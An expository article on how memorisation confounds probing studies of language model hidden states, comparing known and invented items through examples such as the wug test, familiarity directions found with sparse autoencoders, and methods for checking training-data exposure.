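# Memorisation as a confound in studies of language model representations: comparing known and novel items

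## Why recall can look like learned structure

A large language model is a program that learns to predict text by training on enormous amounts of it. To find out what a model has learned, researchers often record its internal activity while it processes a word or sentence, then try to read a property from the recording, such as where a city lies, when a person died, or how dangerous an animal is. A successful readout has two possible explanations. The model may apply a general regularity to anything it reads, or that particular item may have appeared many times in training and the readout has picked up what the model stored about it. Memorisation is therefore a confound, because it can produce the same result that researchers meant to attribute to a general regularity.

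One remedy is to take the same measurement on two sets of items: items the model knows, and items invented for the study, which it cannot know. No published study appears to run this whole procedure on a language model's internal activity, so researchers would have to assemble it from established methods.

### Hidden states, probes and curves

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. A series of layers then revises each list, partly by using information from earlier tokens, and the model uses the final version to predict what comes next. The list for one token at one layer is called a hidden state. The smallest Llama-2 model, which Meta released in 2023, has 32 layers, and each of its hidden states has 4,096 numbers.

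Nobody can read such a list by eye. A probe is a simple model, usually linear, that learns to translate hidden states into a property. A linear probe multiplies each number in the hidden state by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant:

predicted value = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b

The researcher fits the probe's weights to the right answers on one set of items, usually with a penalty on large weights, and then tests the probe on held-out items. A common score is R², which equals 1 minus the ratio of the probe's total squared error to the total squared error of always guessing the average. A perfect probe scores 1, one that does only as well as guessing the average scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0.

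Repeating this at every layer gives a curve, which here means any measurement taken at a series of points and averaged over a set of items. *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (Gurnee and Tegmark, 2023) gives a typical example, in which the curves for the locations of places rise through the first half of the layers and then flatten out.

Testing a probe on held-out items is standard practice, and it detects a probe that has merely memorised its training items, but it doesn't rule out memorisation by the language model. If a probe is trained on Paris and Lagos and then tested on Lima, the language model has still seen Lima in its own training data.

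### An invented animal

In this example, which is invented along with its figures, a researcher wants to know whether a 12-layer model represents how dangerous an animal is. She picks 40 animals that the model surely knows and makes up 40 more. Each animal is described in a sentence with the same structure, such as "the drellin, a heavy river animal that charges at boats", and people rate all 80 for danger. At each layer, the researcher applies a probe that she trained on other animals to the hidden state at the sentence's last token. She uses the last token because these models process text from left to right, so the hidden state at "drellin" can't contain information from the description that follows. She scores each probe reading by how close it is to the human rating, then averages the scores at each layer separately for the known and invented animals, which gives two curves of 12 points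 each.

There is good reason to think that recall alone could place the known animals on a scale such as safe to dangerous. *Semantic projection* (Grand, Blank and colleagues, 2018) placed familiar animals on such scales using word embeddings rather than a modern language model. Word embeddings give each word one fixed list of numbers based on the words it tends to appear near. Subtracting the list for "safe" from the list for "dangerous" defines a line (the study averaged over several near-synonyms at each end), and an animal's position along that line is its danger score. Across a range of categories and properties, such positions recovered human judgments. So a good deal of what people believe about an animal can be looked up by its name. The method cannot score "drellin", because that word has no embedding.

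### What the two explanations predict

Recall means producing a property of an item from what training stored about that item. Learned structure is a regularity that the model also applies to items that were not in its training data. A probe may find that a model represents the hippopotamus as dangerous either because the name retrieves a stored association with danger or because the model infers the danger from "heavy" and "charges at boats". The probe would perform equally well in both cases, and adding another thousand real animals would not distinguish them.

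Testing the probe on invented animals, such as the drellin, can distinguish recall from learned structure. The probe should still work on these animals if it relies on learned structure, but it should do no better than chance if it relies on recall, because the model has no memorised facts about them.

Real models may well both recall which animals are dangerous and work out danger from a description, which is one reason to compare whole curves and not only their highest points. Gurnee and Tegmark cite earlier research that places the recall of facts about a named subject in the early to middle layers. If working out danger from a description takes longer, the curve for invented animals could reach the same height several layers later. Such a gap could also reflect familiarity signals, which are activity that marks an item as known or unknown whatever its other properties. Noise also makes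 measured curves differ, so the comparison needs split-half reliability, the correlation between curves from two random halves of one item set, to show how much disagreement noise alone produces.

### Kinds of memorisation

"Memorisation" has several senses. In the strictest, verbatim memorisation, a model reproduces a training passage word for word. The usual test gives the model the first part of a passage and checks whether it produces the rest exactly. Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025), in *FictionalQA*, contrast this with factual memorisation, in which the model retains the content without the wording. They test for it by asking questions about facts that appeared in training only inside documents. To exclude real-world knowledge, they trained models on synthetic documents about made-up events. They found that the conditions that produce verbatim memorisation may not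 be the ones that favour factual memorisation.

Gist memorisation is looser still. The model retains the general meaning of what it read, but not the wording and perhaps not any single statement of fact. The closest published category is probably "idea memorization" in *Exploring Memorization in Fine-tuned Language Models* (2023), where a model given only the opening of a text produces a condensed version of what came next.

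A high danger reading for the hippopotamus could come from a stored encyclopedia sentence about hippopotamus attacks, from the fact stored in no particular wording, or from a general impression left by hundreds of stories about overturned canoes. A researcher who shows that the model cannot recite the encyclopedia sentence has ruled out only the first of these.

Recall is also learned. *Obliviate* (2025), a paper on making models forget protected text, uses "semantic memorization" for the learning of concepts and calls it generally desirable. *SoK* (2023), a survey of memorisation in language models, lists ideas and algorithms among the things a model can memorise. A model that has memorised an algorithm for addition has learned structure, because it can add pairs of numbers it has never seen together. Asking whether a model "memorised or learned" is therefore unhelpful, but an experiment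 can determine whether a result extends beyond the stored items.

### The wug test

Child psychologists faced this problem long before machine learning researchers did. In *The Child's Learning of English Morphology*, Jean Berko (1958) observed that a child who says "witches" may have memorised the word, but a child who gives "gutches" as the plural of "gutch" must have a rule, because Berko had made the word up. She showed children between about four and seven a picture of a birdlike creature and told them it was a wug. She then showed them two and let them finish the sentence, and 91% said "wugs". Decades later, according to The American Scholar's *What Toddlers Know They Don't Know About Plurals*, Berko (by then Jean Berko Gleason) said the study had clearly shown that young children have rules.

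That is the part everyone remembers. For the present purpose a less famous pair of words is more useful. Berko also asked for the plural of "glass", which the children knew, and of "tass", which she had patterned after it. They got "glasses" right 91% of the time and "tasses" 36% of the time. Most of them (62%) insisted on one tass, two tass. Age made the gap wider:

| Word | Preschool, correct | First grade, correct |
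|---|---|---|
| glasses (known) | 75% | 99% |
| tasses (novel) | 28% | 39% |

The improvement on "glasses" was statistically significant, but the improvement on "tasses" was not. Someone who had tested only real words would have concluded that these children knew the full adult rule and were getting better at applying it. In fact, the children had a rule for adding a plain "s" or "z" sound, plus a stock of memorised plurals. Finding this out required comparing a known word with a novel word that had the same ending, and the result differed between kinds of plural.

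Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2026), in *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*, apply the same logic to language models' answers, though not to their hidden states. They compare testing a model on published material to setting an exam from the homework questions, where a good mark could come from either memory or understanding. So they matched published stories about rule-breaking, such as one in which a guide dog enters a restaurant that bans dogs, with new stories written after the models' training had ended. Both the wording of the rule and its purpose affected the models' verdicts on the new stories, as they had on the old ones.

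However, all four models in that first experiment gave the wording less weight in the new stories. This could be a sign of memorisation, but the human participants also shifted slightly in the same direction, so at least part of the difference probably came from the stories themselves. A gap between known and novel items is evidence about memorisation only to the extent that the items are otherwise alike.

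### Probes for space and time

The best-known dispute of this kind concerns work by Gurnee and Tegmark, who ran the names of tens of thousands of places, historical figures, artworks and news headlines through Llama-2 and trained linear probes to predict each item's location or date. On the largest model, R² reached 0.91 for the locations of places around the world and 0.84 for the years historical figures died.

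The model could be expected to know nearly every item in these sets. For the world places, Gurnee and Tegmark kept only those whose Wikipedia pages had at least 5,000 views in three years, as a proxy for whether a model would have heard of them. Their weakest results came from the New York City set, which is full of individual schools, churches and bus stations, and where R² was 0.36. They attributed this to the places' obscurity. That is surely right, and it means that the readout depends on how often and in what form an item occurred in training.

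In *muddles about models* (2023), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus accepted the paper's results but not its conclusion. He quoted it as claiming that models learn "literal world models" (the abstract's wording is now "basic ingredients of a world model") and replied that a correlation between where cities are and what people write about them is no substitute for a map. The probe had placed several North American cities in the Atlantic. His colleague Ernie Davis suggested asking the model for the distance between one of those cities and a correctly placed one, to see whether the answer would be wrong in the way the misplaced position implies. Davis was willing to bet that it would not.

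Gurnee and Tegmark also worried that the model might store only which country each place is in. A probe could then learn a typical position for every country and produce a fairly accurate map even if the model contained no such map. They tested this by leaving whole countries out of the probe's training. For each place, they measured error as the share of places whose predicted positions were closer to its true position than its own prediction was, so random guessing gives 0.5. On the largest model, the error rose from 0.07 to 0.16. The probe tended to get the direction of a missing country right and its actual position wrong, which they called weak evidence for a genuine spatial representation. The result is relevant to how the model organises information it has learned, but it can't show how the model would handle a place absent from its own training data, because Llama-2's training data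 covered the missing countries at length.

How far can storage alone go? Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, replaced the language model with what amounts to a lookup table, a set of fixed vectors with one entry per Wikipedia article and no processing of the name at all. On the places and people that the table covers, the comparison with the smallest Llama-2 model came out like this:

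| R² of a linear probe on | Latitude | Longitude | Year of death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed vectors, one per article | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.82 |

Barenholtz acknowledges that the table has an unfair advantage, because it already distinguishes places that share a name, such as Springfield, and comes from Wikipedia, the source of the data. Llama-2 also places cities more precisely, with a median error of about 760 km against the table's 2,450 km. But a high R² is easy to achieve. Putting every place at the average position of its country gives an R² of 0.96 or better, which is higher than Llama-2's. Barenholtz concludes that accurate decoding cannot show that the model has a map, not that the model lacks one.

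Testing a probe on an invented city can't settle whether the locations a model recalls form a map. The probe will return coordinates for a made-up city such as Port Varrow, as it will for any list of numbers, but there are no correct coordinates to check them against, so a bad score would mean nothing. Port Varrow acquires a location only if the text implies one, say by calling it a fishing town an hour's drive north of Lisbon. If the probe then places it in Portugal, this shows that the model can infer a location from a description. Gurnee and Tegmark were asking about recalled locations. Nobody doubts that Llama-2 has to recall where Lima is, but there is disagreement over whether the positions it recalls form a map. Barenholtz's proposal for future tests avoids the problem of having no correct answer by using items whose described location or date differs from what their names and neighbours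 would suggest.

The comparison of known and novel items therefore works only for properties that a reader could infer from the model's input text. Danger, size and mood usually qualify, but birthdays and map coordinates do not unless the text reveals them. The easiest way to find out whether a property qualifies is to ask people. Grand and colleagues measured how well their human raters agreed with one another, and dropped four of their 56 pairings of category and property, including the temperature of cities, because agreement was close to zero. The same check can be used for the invented animals. If people who have read only the sentence cannot agree about the drellin, there is no right answer for the probe to find.

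## How models encode familiar and unfamiliar items differently

Suppose people agree that the drellin is as dangerous as the hippopotamus. The hidden states for the two animals may still differ because only the hippopotamus appeared in the model's training data. Researchers have found signs of familiarity in hidden states, and have changed how models answer questions by altering those signs. A known item and a novel one may therefore have different hidden states whatever property the researcher is studying.

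### Directions for known and unknown names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, searched for familiarity signals in Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google. Their tool was the sparse autoencoder, a separate small network that rewrites each hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a very large dictionary. Each direction is a fixed list of numbers, as long as the hidden state. Each also has an activation, a number that stays at zero unless the direction is in use:

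hidden state ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + … + constant

Here the d's are the directions and the a's are their activations. Training rewards the autoencoder for reproducing the hidden state accurately and penalises it for every activation above zero. Because of that penalty, only a few directions are active at once, and people can often see what an active direction responds to. Unlike a probe, the autoencoder learns its dictionary of directions without labelled examples. Ferrando and colleagues needed labels only to search the finished dictionary for directions that tracked familiarity.

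To get those labels, they took basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata, a public database, and had the model complete facts about each one. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and discarded the rest. A minor basketball player with a Wikidata entry may well have appeared in the training data even if the model could not recall any of the facts, so the labels reflect what the model retained and only indirectly what was in its training data.

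The team then scored every direction at every layer, using the hidden state at the last token of each name. The score was the share of known entities on which the direction was active, minus the share of unknown entities on which it was active. A direction that was active on every known entity and no unknown one would score 1. In the smaller Gemma model, the best scores rose through the early layers, peaked around layer 9 and then levelled off. To find directions that worked for all four kinds of entity, the team ranked each direction by its worst score across the four. The best of these general directions were also in the middle layers.

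The top "unknown" direction is active on "Michael Joordan", a film called "20 Angry Men" and a Beatles song called "Turquoise Submarine". The team also tested 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. The unknown directions were active more often on these titles and the known directions less often, although the team could not rule out that some titles had appeared in training as ordinary phrases.

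A direction can correlate with familiarity without the model using it, so the researchers tested its effect by steering, which means adding a multiple of the direction to the hidden states while the model is answering. They asked the chat version of the model 100 questions about unknown entities, some of which it already declined to answer. Turning up the unknown direction made it decline nearly all of them, as well as a question about a famous basketball player. Turning up the known direction reduced refusals only slightly, but in one case the model made up an answer about Wilson Brown, a nonexistent player it had previously declined to discuss. Editing the model's weights so that nothing could write to the unknown direction cut refusals sharply.

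These interventions were strong, with an added vector about twice as long as the hidden state it was added to, and their effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B. Still, they are good evidence that the familiarity signal has a causal effect. Ferrando and colleagues also traced part of that effect. Some attention heads, the components that move information from one token to another, normally carry facts from a name to the end of the prompt. The unknown direction suppresses those heads' attention to the name. The familiarity signal therefore changes what later layers receive, so it could alter a curve at layers well beyond the one where it first appears.

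### Putting a name together

Familiarity also affects how completely a model combines the tokens of a name into one hidden state. Most names span several tokens. "Mandelbrot", for example, can split into "Mand", "el", "bro" and "t". Researchers who study entities usually use the hidden state at the last token, here "t", to represent the whole name. Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski (2025) tested how much of the name that hidden state contains in *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models*. They fed the model only the hidden state and a learned vector that acts as an instruction to write out the name, then counted how often the output matched the name exactly.

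The best models, all with 7 billion weights or fewer, rebuilt up to 65% of the names. To check whether this reflected a general ability to recover the last few tokens, the team ran the same test on random three-token stretches of the same text, where the success rate was 9%. When the original sentence was available for copying, the rates rose to 93% for names and only 19% for random stretches.

How often a name occurred in the Pile, a large public text collection, affected the success rate more than the number of tokens did. Morand and colleagues nevertheless conclude that models have mechanisms for representing any multi-token entity, including ones they never saw in training. These findings suggest that a model would represent "drellin" as a name but store less of it in the final token than it does for a common name. A researcher who measured danger at the name's last token could find a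 gap between known and invented animals for this reason alone. Measuring at the end of the sentence, as in the running example, is safer because the model can use every token of the name by then.

### A memorisation signature that carries over to unseen texts

The evidence so far concerns names. Rupa and Andy (2026) asked a similar question about whole passages in *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, which examines whether methods for deleting memorised text from a model really delete it. They wanted to know whether memorised passages have something in common in the hidden states, beyond the words of any particular passage.

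Rupa and Andy collected texts that each model reproduces well, mostly software licences and other boilerplate, and paired each with a paraphrase in the same style that the model does not reproduce. The MIT licence begins "Permission is hereby granted", and its paraphrase begins "Permission is explicitly denied, under all conditions". A probe can separate one such pair perfectly from the wording alone, so they used leave-one-out testing, training the probe on all the pairs but one, testing it on the remaining pair, and repeating this until every pair had served as the test. Each text appeared after 24 different neutral openings, which gave 48 test cases per pair.

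An accuracy above 50% is hard to interpret without knowing what accuracy the same procedure would produce if memorisation made no difference. Rupa and Andy estimated this with two baselines, or nulls. For the shuffled-label null, they scrambled the labels "memorised" and "control" in the training data. Accuracy then stayed near 50%, which shows that the procedure doesn't score above chance when the training labels are random.

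The stricter "pure-distinguishability" null uses another paraphrase of every text (the MIT licence became "Authorization is hereby withheld, universally and permanently") and tests whether the same kind of probe can tell the two sets of paraphrases apart. The model had memorised neither set, so any success had to come from incidental but consistent differences in wording and style. In the middle layers, accuracy reached roughly 70% on GPT-2 Medium and 80% on Mistral-7B. A study with only the shuffled-label null would have counted all of this as memorisation.

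Rupa and Andy subtract this null from the main result, and call what remains the memorisation-specific gap. Averaged over layers, it was largest on Pythia-70M (0.347), followed by Mistral-7B (0.297) and GPT-2 Medium (0.191). The pools behind these averages are tiny, with eight, five and seven pairs of texts respectively. For Pythia-70M, a model with six layers and 70 million weights, the curve looks like this:

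| Layer | Memorised text vs paraphrase | Paraphrase vs paraphrase | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (before the first layer) | 0.563 | 0.500 | 0.063 |
| 1 | 0.648 | 0.533 | 0.116 |
| 2 | 0.875 | 0.568 | 0.307 |
| 3 | 0.794 | 0.503 | 0.291 |
| 4 | 0.924 | 0.494 | 0.430 |
| 5 | 0.891 | 0.488 | 0.403 |
| 6 | 0.992 | 0.455 | 0.537 |

The gap peaks at different depths in different models. In GPT-2 Medium it was largest at layer 21 of 24, and in Mistral-7B at layer 11 of 32. The peak also moved within the Pythia family, even with the same seven pairs of texts. It fell at about two thirds of the model's depth with 70 million parameters, 92% with 160 million, 38% with 410 million and 69% with 1 billion. With so few texts, some of this variation is probably noise. But a researcher who checks only the layer where an earlier study found a familiarity signal in another model could easily miss it.

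The most awkward result comes from an untrained Pythia-70M with random weights. It cannot have memorised anything, yet its average gap was 0.188, compared with 0.323 for the trained model on the same seven pairs. More than half of the average effect can therefore arise without any memory. In the untrained model, the gap was largest at the first layer (0.327) and had vanished by the last, whereas in the trained model it reached 0.643 at layer 4 and was still 0.241 at the last layer. Rupa and Andy therefore base their claims on the deeper layers, which seems right.

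The MIT licence suggests one way a gap could survive the subtraction in a model that has memorised nothing. The original grants permission and both paraphrases refuse it, so a probe could use that difference to separate the original from either paraphrase, but not to tell the two paraphrases apart. The pure-distinguishability null can't remove a difference from the original that both sets of controls share. When Rupa and Andy compared 12 memorised and control continuations with the same opening and closely matched vocabulary, accuracy on held-out cases was 59% to 73% across the layers, which is above chance but far below the 99% in the table.

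They also ran a larger test in which a search of the training data confirmed that every text appeared there. From 4,000 documents in the Pile, Pythia's training data, they picked the 30 that Pythia-70M could continue most accurately and matched them with control documents that it continued poorly. The model predicted 98% of the next tokens correctly in the first group and 35% in the controls. The gap peaked at 0.413, and no single text among the 30 accounted for it.

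This probe detected something closer to retention, as with the labels that Ferrando and colleagues used. It can't have detected mere exposure, because the controls were in the training data too. However, 28 of the 30 memorised texts came from the code-sharing site GitHub, and repetitive code is easy to continue whether or not a model has stored it. Both sets of controls were hard to continue, so the null would again fail to remove the difference.

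The signal is also partly independent of recall. When Rupa and Andy removed the probe's learned direction at layer 4 of Pythia-70M, the gap there fell from 0.643 to 0.161, but the model still recited the texts almost as well as before. Later layers partly rebuilt the signal. If the same holds for facts about animals, a familiarity signal could separate the hippopotamus from the drellin even at layers where the model recalls nothing about hippopotamuses.

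### Well-known fiction is familiar too

Characters from popular books and films are unsuitable as novel items because, although fictional, they appear many times in a model's training data. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Maynard and colleagues, 2025) compared familiar fictional items with novel ones in 21 open models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, with 3 billion to 72 billion weights.

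Their materials were short statements about where cities are, what drugs treat and what words mean. Some were true ("The city of Surat is located in India") and some were false. Others came from well-known fiction, such as one placing Bikini Bottom in the Pacific Ocean. The rest used names the team had invented for the study, such as one placing the city of Norminsk in Jamoates. The team based one set of invented names on the letter patterns of the real statements and another on those of the fictional ones. They checked the names against databases and web searches to remove existing ones.

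The researchers trained a probe to separate true statements from all others, using hidden states from a layer that earlier work had found suitable. They then relabelled one group, such as the invented statements, as true and retrained the probe. If the boundary between "true" and "not true" has to move far to include the relabelled group, some statements that are actually true may end up on the wrong side. The researchers measured the share of held-out true statements that the original probe classified as true but the retrained probe did not.

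Hardly any did, with rates below 2% for cities, 4% for drugs and 8% for words, whichever group the team relabelled. Invented statements often moved the boundary at least as much as fictional ones, particularly for drugs and words, but the order was not consistent. Dies and colleagues point out that with rates this low, small differences can change the ranking. The results are at best suggestive evidence about hidden states.

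The effect on the models' answers was much larger. Here the team put 100 statements from one group in front of a question about whether a real statement was true, and counted how many correct answers the model abandoned. The median rates across models were:

| Statements placed before the question | Cities | Word definitions |
|---|---|---|
| Invented, letter patterns of the real statements | 51% | 49% |
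| Invented, letter patterns of the fictional statements | 53% | 67% |
| Well-known fiction | 27% | 34% |
| Well-known fiction, only statements true in the story | 17% | 29% |

The letter patterns of the names can't explain this, because both invented sets did more damage than the fictional set. The models' predictions also support a difference in familiarity between the sets. On average, the models gave the highest probability to the key words in real statements, a lower one to those in fictional statements, and the lowest to those in invented statements.

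But the sets differ in more than familiarity. The Pacific Ocean is a real place, and anyone can guess that a snozzberry is a type of berry, but in "Dostab is a scencer", one of the invented definitions, both nouns are meaningless. Part of the effect may come from filling the prompt with 100 meaningless sentences. Dies and colleagues accept that their checks can't fully separate familiarity from everything that accompanies it. In a comparison of known and novel animals, a dragon from a famous story counts as known, like the hippopotamus, rather than novel, like the drellin.

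### Familiarity comes in degrees

Researchers have to classify each item as known or novel, but some items appear in a model's training data millions of times and others only twice. The clearest measurements of how this frequency affects models come from text-to-image models. *NAMESAKES* (Alper, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) examined the faces these models generate, not their hidden states, so its results are relevant here only by analogy.

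The researchers took 1,269 public figures from Wikipedia, spread evenly from the very famous to the obscure, and measured fame by page views. For each real name they made a similar false one, such as Jolie Fuster for Jodie Foster. Each model generated four images for every name. If a model has memorised a person's face, the four images should resemble one another and look unlike the images for any other name. If it hasn't, it generates a face based on the sex, age or ethnicity the name suggests, and the four images vary more. The researchers used similarity within a name and difference from other names to train a classifier to separate real names from altered ones.

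Its score is the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen real name above a randomly chosen altered one. Guessing would give 0.5. Splitting the real names at the median level of fame gave these scores:

| Image model | More famous half | Less famous half |
|---|---|---|
| SDXL-Base | 0.947 | 0.760 |
| SDXL-Turbo | 0.835 | 0.650 |
| Flux1-Dev | 0.888 | 0.639 |
| Flux1-Schnell | 0.844 | 0.681 |

For the least famous tenth, the scores were between 0.41 and 0.56, about what guessing would give. Alper and colleagues therefore have a good argument that fame, and not the alteration, produced most of the difference. Some of the altered names look odd ("J. Paul Gerry" became "Jr. Poul Gatty"), but the obscure names were altered in the same way, and the classifier could not use odd spelling to tell them from their altered versions.

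If language models behave similarly, a set of 40 "known" animals that runs from the lion to a little-known shrew varies in familiarity. The shrew may be closer in familiarity to the drellin than to the lion, and averaging all 40 would hide this.

### How familiarity can shift a curve

All this matters for the comparison because a familiarity signal can separate the known and novel curves even if the model represents danger in exactly the same way for both. The reason lies in the weighted sum that a linear probe computes. Suppose that being unfamiliar adds the same list of numbers, f₁, f₂ and so on, to the hidden state of every invented animal. The probe's reading for each of them then changes by

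w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + …

This sum is zero only if the probe's danger direction is at right angles to the familiarity direction, which is not guaranteed. The researcher in the running example trained her danger probe on other animals. If those were real, the famous ones may also have been the dangerous ones, since animals like lions, sharks and crocodiles get a lot of coverage. The probe would then have learned to treat fame as a sign of danger, and it would rate every invented animal as safer than it should.

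Suppose people rate three known animals at 2, 5 and 8 for danger, and the probe gives the same readings. People also rate three invented animals at 2, 5 and 8, but the familiarity signal lowers each reading by 1.5, so the probe gives 0.5, 3.5 and 6.5. The probe still orders and spaces the invented animals correctly, but if the researcher scores it by how close each reading is to the human rating, it scores worse on them than on the known animals. Across layers, this gap would be widest where the familiarity signal influences the probe most. If those were the early to middle layers, where earlier research places the recall of facts, the gap would look just like the effect of recalling that hippopotamuses are dangerous.

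Two precautions can avoid some of this. Correlating readings with ratings within each set, instead of measuring how close they are, removes any shift that is the same for every item. Training the danger probe on both real and invented animals also helps, provided that both groups contain the same spread of dangerous and harmless ones. If most of the invented animals were harmless, the probe could learn to predict danger from familiarity. Neither precaution addresses the effect on attention that Ferrando and colleagues found, in which the unknown signal changes the information that later layers receive. A correlation could then fall because less of the description reached the end of the sentence.

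The researcher can at least check for a familiarity signal where she takes her measurements. Ferrando and colleagues found theirs at the last token of a name, and it may not last to the end of a sentence about boats and heavy river animals. She could train a second probe at each layer to separate known animals from invented ones, test it on animals left out of its training, and compare the result with how well the same method separates two batches of invented animals. This follows the design of Rupa and Andy. She could also copy their use of an untrained model. If a probe can still separate the hippopotamus from the drellin using a network with random weights, it is probably picking up the format of the names, such as their length or spelling, and she needs to match the items better before she compares any curves.

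## Checking which items the model has met

The researcher in the running example has so far assumed that the hippopotamus is known to the model and the drellin is novel, but both labels need evidence. To call an animal novel, she has to show that it was absent from the training data. To call one known, she has to show that it appeared in the training data and that the model retained something about it. Some animals will be neither, such as an obscure shrew that appeared in two documents and left no trace in the model.

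To find out whether an item was in a model's training data, researchers can insert it themselves, search the data, compare the item's date with the data's cutoff date, or test what the model can produce about it. Inserting items gives the strongest evidence but is possible with very few models. Anyone can test what a model produces, but the results are the hardest to interpret.

### Inserting items at random

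Someone who controls the training data can choose at random which items go into it. Wei, Godbole and colleagues did this in *HUBBLE* with pairs of models that have 1 billion or 8 billion weights. The standard model in each pair trained on ordinary English web text. The perturbed model trained in the same way on the same text, with book passages, biographies, test questions and other material inserted. The team chose at random how many copies of each item to insert, from none to 256. Before training, they removed 7,540 web documents that matched the inserted texts, so that the counts would be accurate.

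The number of copies of each item was set by lottery, so items with no copies and items with 256 copies differ only by chance in style, age or difficulty. Some of the biographies describe made-up people and were generated from a template with a name, a nationality, a birthday and other details. Researchers can therefore already use the perturbed models to compare known and novel people from the same pool. They can also run any of the biographies through the standard model, which was trained on none of them.

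Random insertion establishes exposure, but the model may not retain the items. When the team inserted items only during the first quarter of training, the finished model had not memorised them. With the same number of copies, models trained on 500 billion tokens also memorised items less strongly than models trained on 100 billion. Wording mattered less, as models trained on paraphrased biographies still learned personal details, so a paraphrase counts as exposure.

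The main drawback is the amount of computation required. The Hubble project used about 200,000 hours of GPU time, and its largest training set was still a thirtieth the size of Llama 3's. Only the big developers can run this experiment on a leading model.

### Searching the training data

A few developers publish all of their training data, so researchers can search it for specific items. The public index infini-gram counts how often an exact sequence of tokens occurs in the training data of models such as OLMo-2 and Pythia. For *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026), Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech built a similar index of the roughly 6 trillion tokens behind OLMo 3. Building it took more than 60,000 hours of processor time, and it fills 52 terabytes. Most open-weight models can't be checked this way, because their developers release the weights but not the data.

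A match shows that the exact text was in the data, and matches are surprisingly common. Barmina and colleagues searched OLMo 3's data for 2,000 everyday English sentences written by volunteers and found 826 of them word for word. A researcher who writes her own sentences should therefore search for those as well as for the animals' names.

A search that finds nothing is weaker evidence. Nik Khah (2026), in *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded*, used infini-gram to count copies of sentences from classic novels, and found that a 140-word paragraph typically returned zero even though the data held many copies of the book. A curly quotation mark or a misplaced line break can prevent an exact match. Nik Khah therefore searched for sentences of 10 to 16 words and treated every count as a minimum. A broken search also returns zero, so each batch began with the opening words of *Pride and Prejudice*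 and stopped if they returned no match. Even a working search missed some of the training data, because the index did not cover the separate mix of texts used at the end of OLMo-2's training.

Exact search cannot detect paraphrases or translations. Some newer tools tolerate a few changed words, but an English search will still miss a Portuguese article about the same animal. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, argue that a near-duplicate of a training text should count as part of the training data, since the model has been trained on its content. By that standard it is hard to prove that a story is novel. It is easier to check an invented name, because the researcher can search for "drellin", its plural and its likely misspellings.

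### Relying on a cut-off date

If a developer states when its training data ended, anything created later should be novel to the model. This check works even when the training data is secret, and Nunes and colleagues used it for their new stories about rule-breaking. However, the cutoff date doesn't show that any particular older item was in the training data.

New texts can also contain old material. Cooper and colleagues used *Sunrise on the Reaping*, a recent Hunger Games novel, as an unseen counterpart to *The Hunger Games*. The new novel repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven", which was certainly in the model's training data, so they first had to find and remove such quotations.

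Dates cause another problem. Recent Wikipedia articles mention recent years and events, and Wei and colleagues point out that such cues undermined a popular benchmark that had sorted articles by date. Anyone could tell its two groups apart without knowing what the model had seen. A probe could pick up the same cues from hidden states, and the researcher would mistake a difference in subject matter for a difference in familiarity.

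### Five tests of a model's behaviour

The remaining option is to ask the model. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *ANIMASK*, needed stories that six language models had never read, because they wanted to see how the models would play the characters without knowing the plot. They chose 20 English short stories published in 2026 and 20 unpublished Chinese drama scripts. They then checked every story on every model with five tests:

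1. Recognition: the model reads the first 300 words and tries to identify the work.
2. Name cloze: the model reads a 50-word passage with one character's name blanked out and fills in the name.
3. Continuation: the model reads 60 words and tries to produce the exact words that follow. The score depends on how many four-word sequences it reproduces and on the longest stretch it gets right.
4. Ending: the model reads the title and a summary of the opening situation, then predicts how the story ends.
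5. Title: the model has to show whether it knows the story from its title, author and place of publication.

The continuation test checks for verbatim memory, while the ending test can also detect memory of the plot without the wording. Zhang and colleagues kept a story only if no test produced evidence that any model had memorised it.

Some of the tests raised alarms, but the team reviewed each alarm by hand and concluded that none came from memory. Some characters had names that were easy to guess, and the scene headers were predictable because they were similar throughout each script. Other alarms came from technical faults and disappeared when the team reran the test. The team replaced one story because any model could guess its masked names, and kept scripts whose endings merely followed genre conventions.

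High guessing rates produce many false alarms in a study of this size. Suppose, for illustration, that a model fills in the right name 5% of the time without having read the story. Testing 40 stories on six models would then produce about 12 correct answers by luck. Reviewing these by hand requires judgment, and reviewers who want to keep their stories may be too ready to dismiss correct answers as luck. Measuring the guessing rate directly is safer.

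### Measuring the guessing rate

Cooper and colleagues do this by running the same test on control items that the model cannot have seen. They compare each item's score with the scores of N controls:

p = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high) / (N + 1)

A small p means that a model would rarely score this well by guessing. The researcher picks an acceptable error rate in advance, such as 5%, and concludes that the model has memorised an item only if p is no higher than that rate. With 40 invented animals as controls, the lowest possible p is 1/41, or about 2.4%. An error rate of 1% would need at least 99 controls. The rate applies to each item separately, so testing 40 unseen animals at 5% would produce about two false claims of memorisation on average.

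The method depends on controls that resemble the items under test. Cooper and colleagues gave OLMo 2 32B the first 50 tokens of 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data, and the model reproduced the next 10 tokens exactly in 7.54% of cases. They estimated the false-alarm rate using 5,000 passages from articles dated after the training cut-off. It was 1.84%, about a quarter of the rate for the training passages. When they required 50 matching tokens, the success rate fell to 0.74% and the false-alarm rate to 0.04%, so the longer matches were much stronger evidence of memorisation. For models whose training data is secret, *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) likewise requires output so long and so close to the original that memorisation is by far the most likely explanation.

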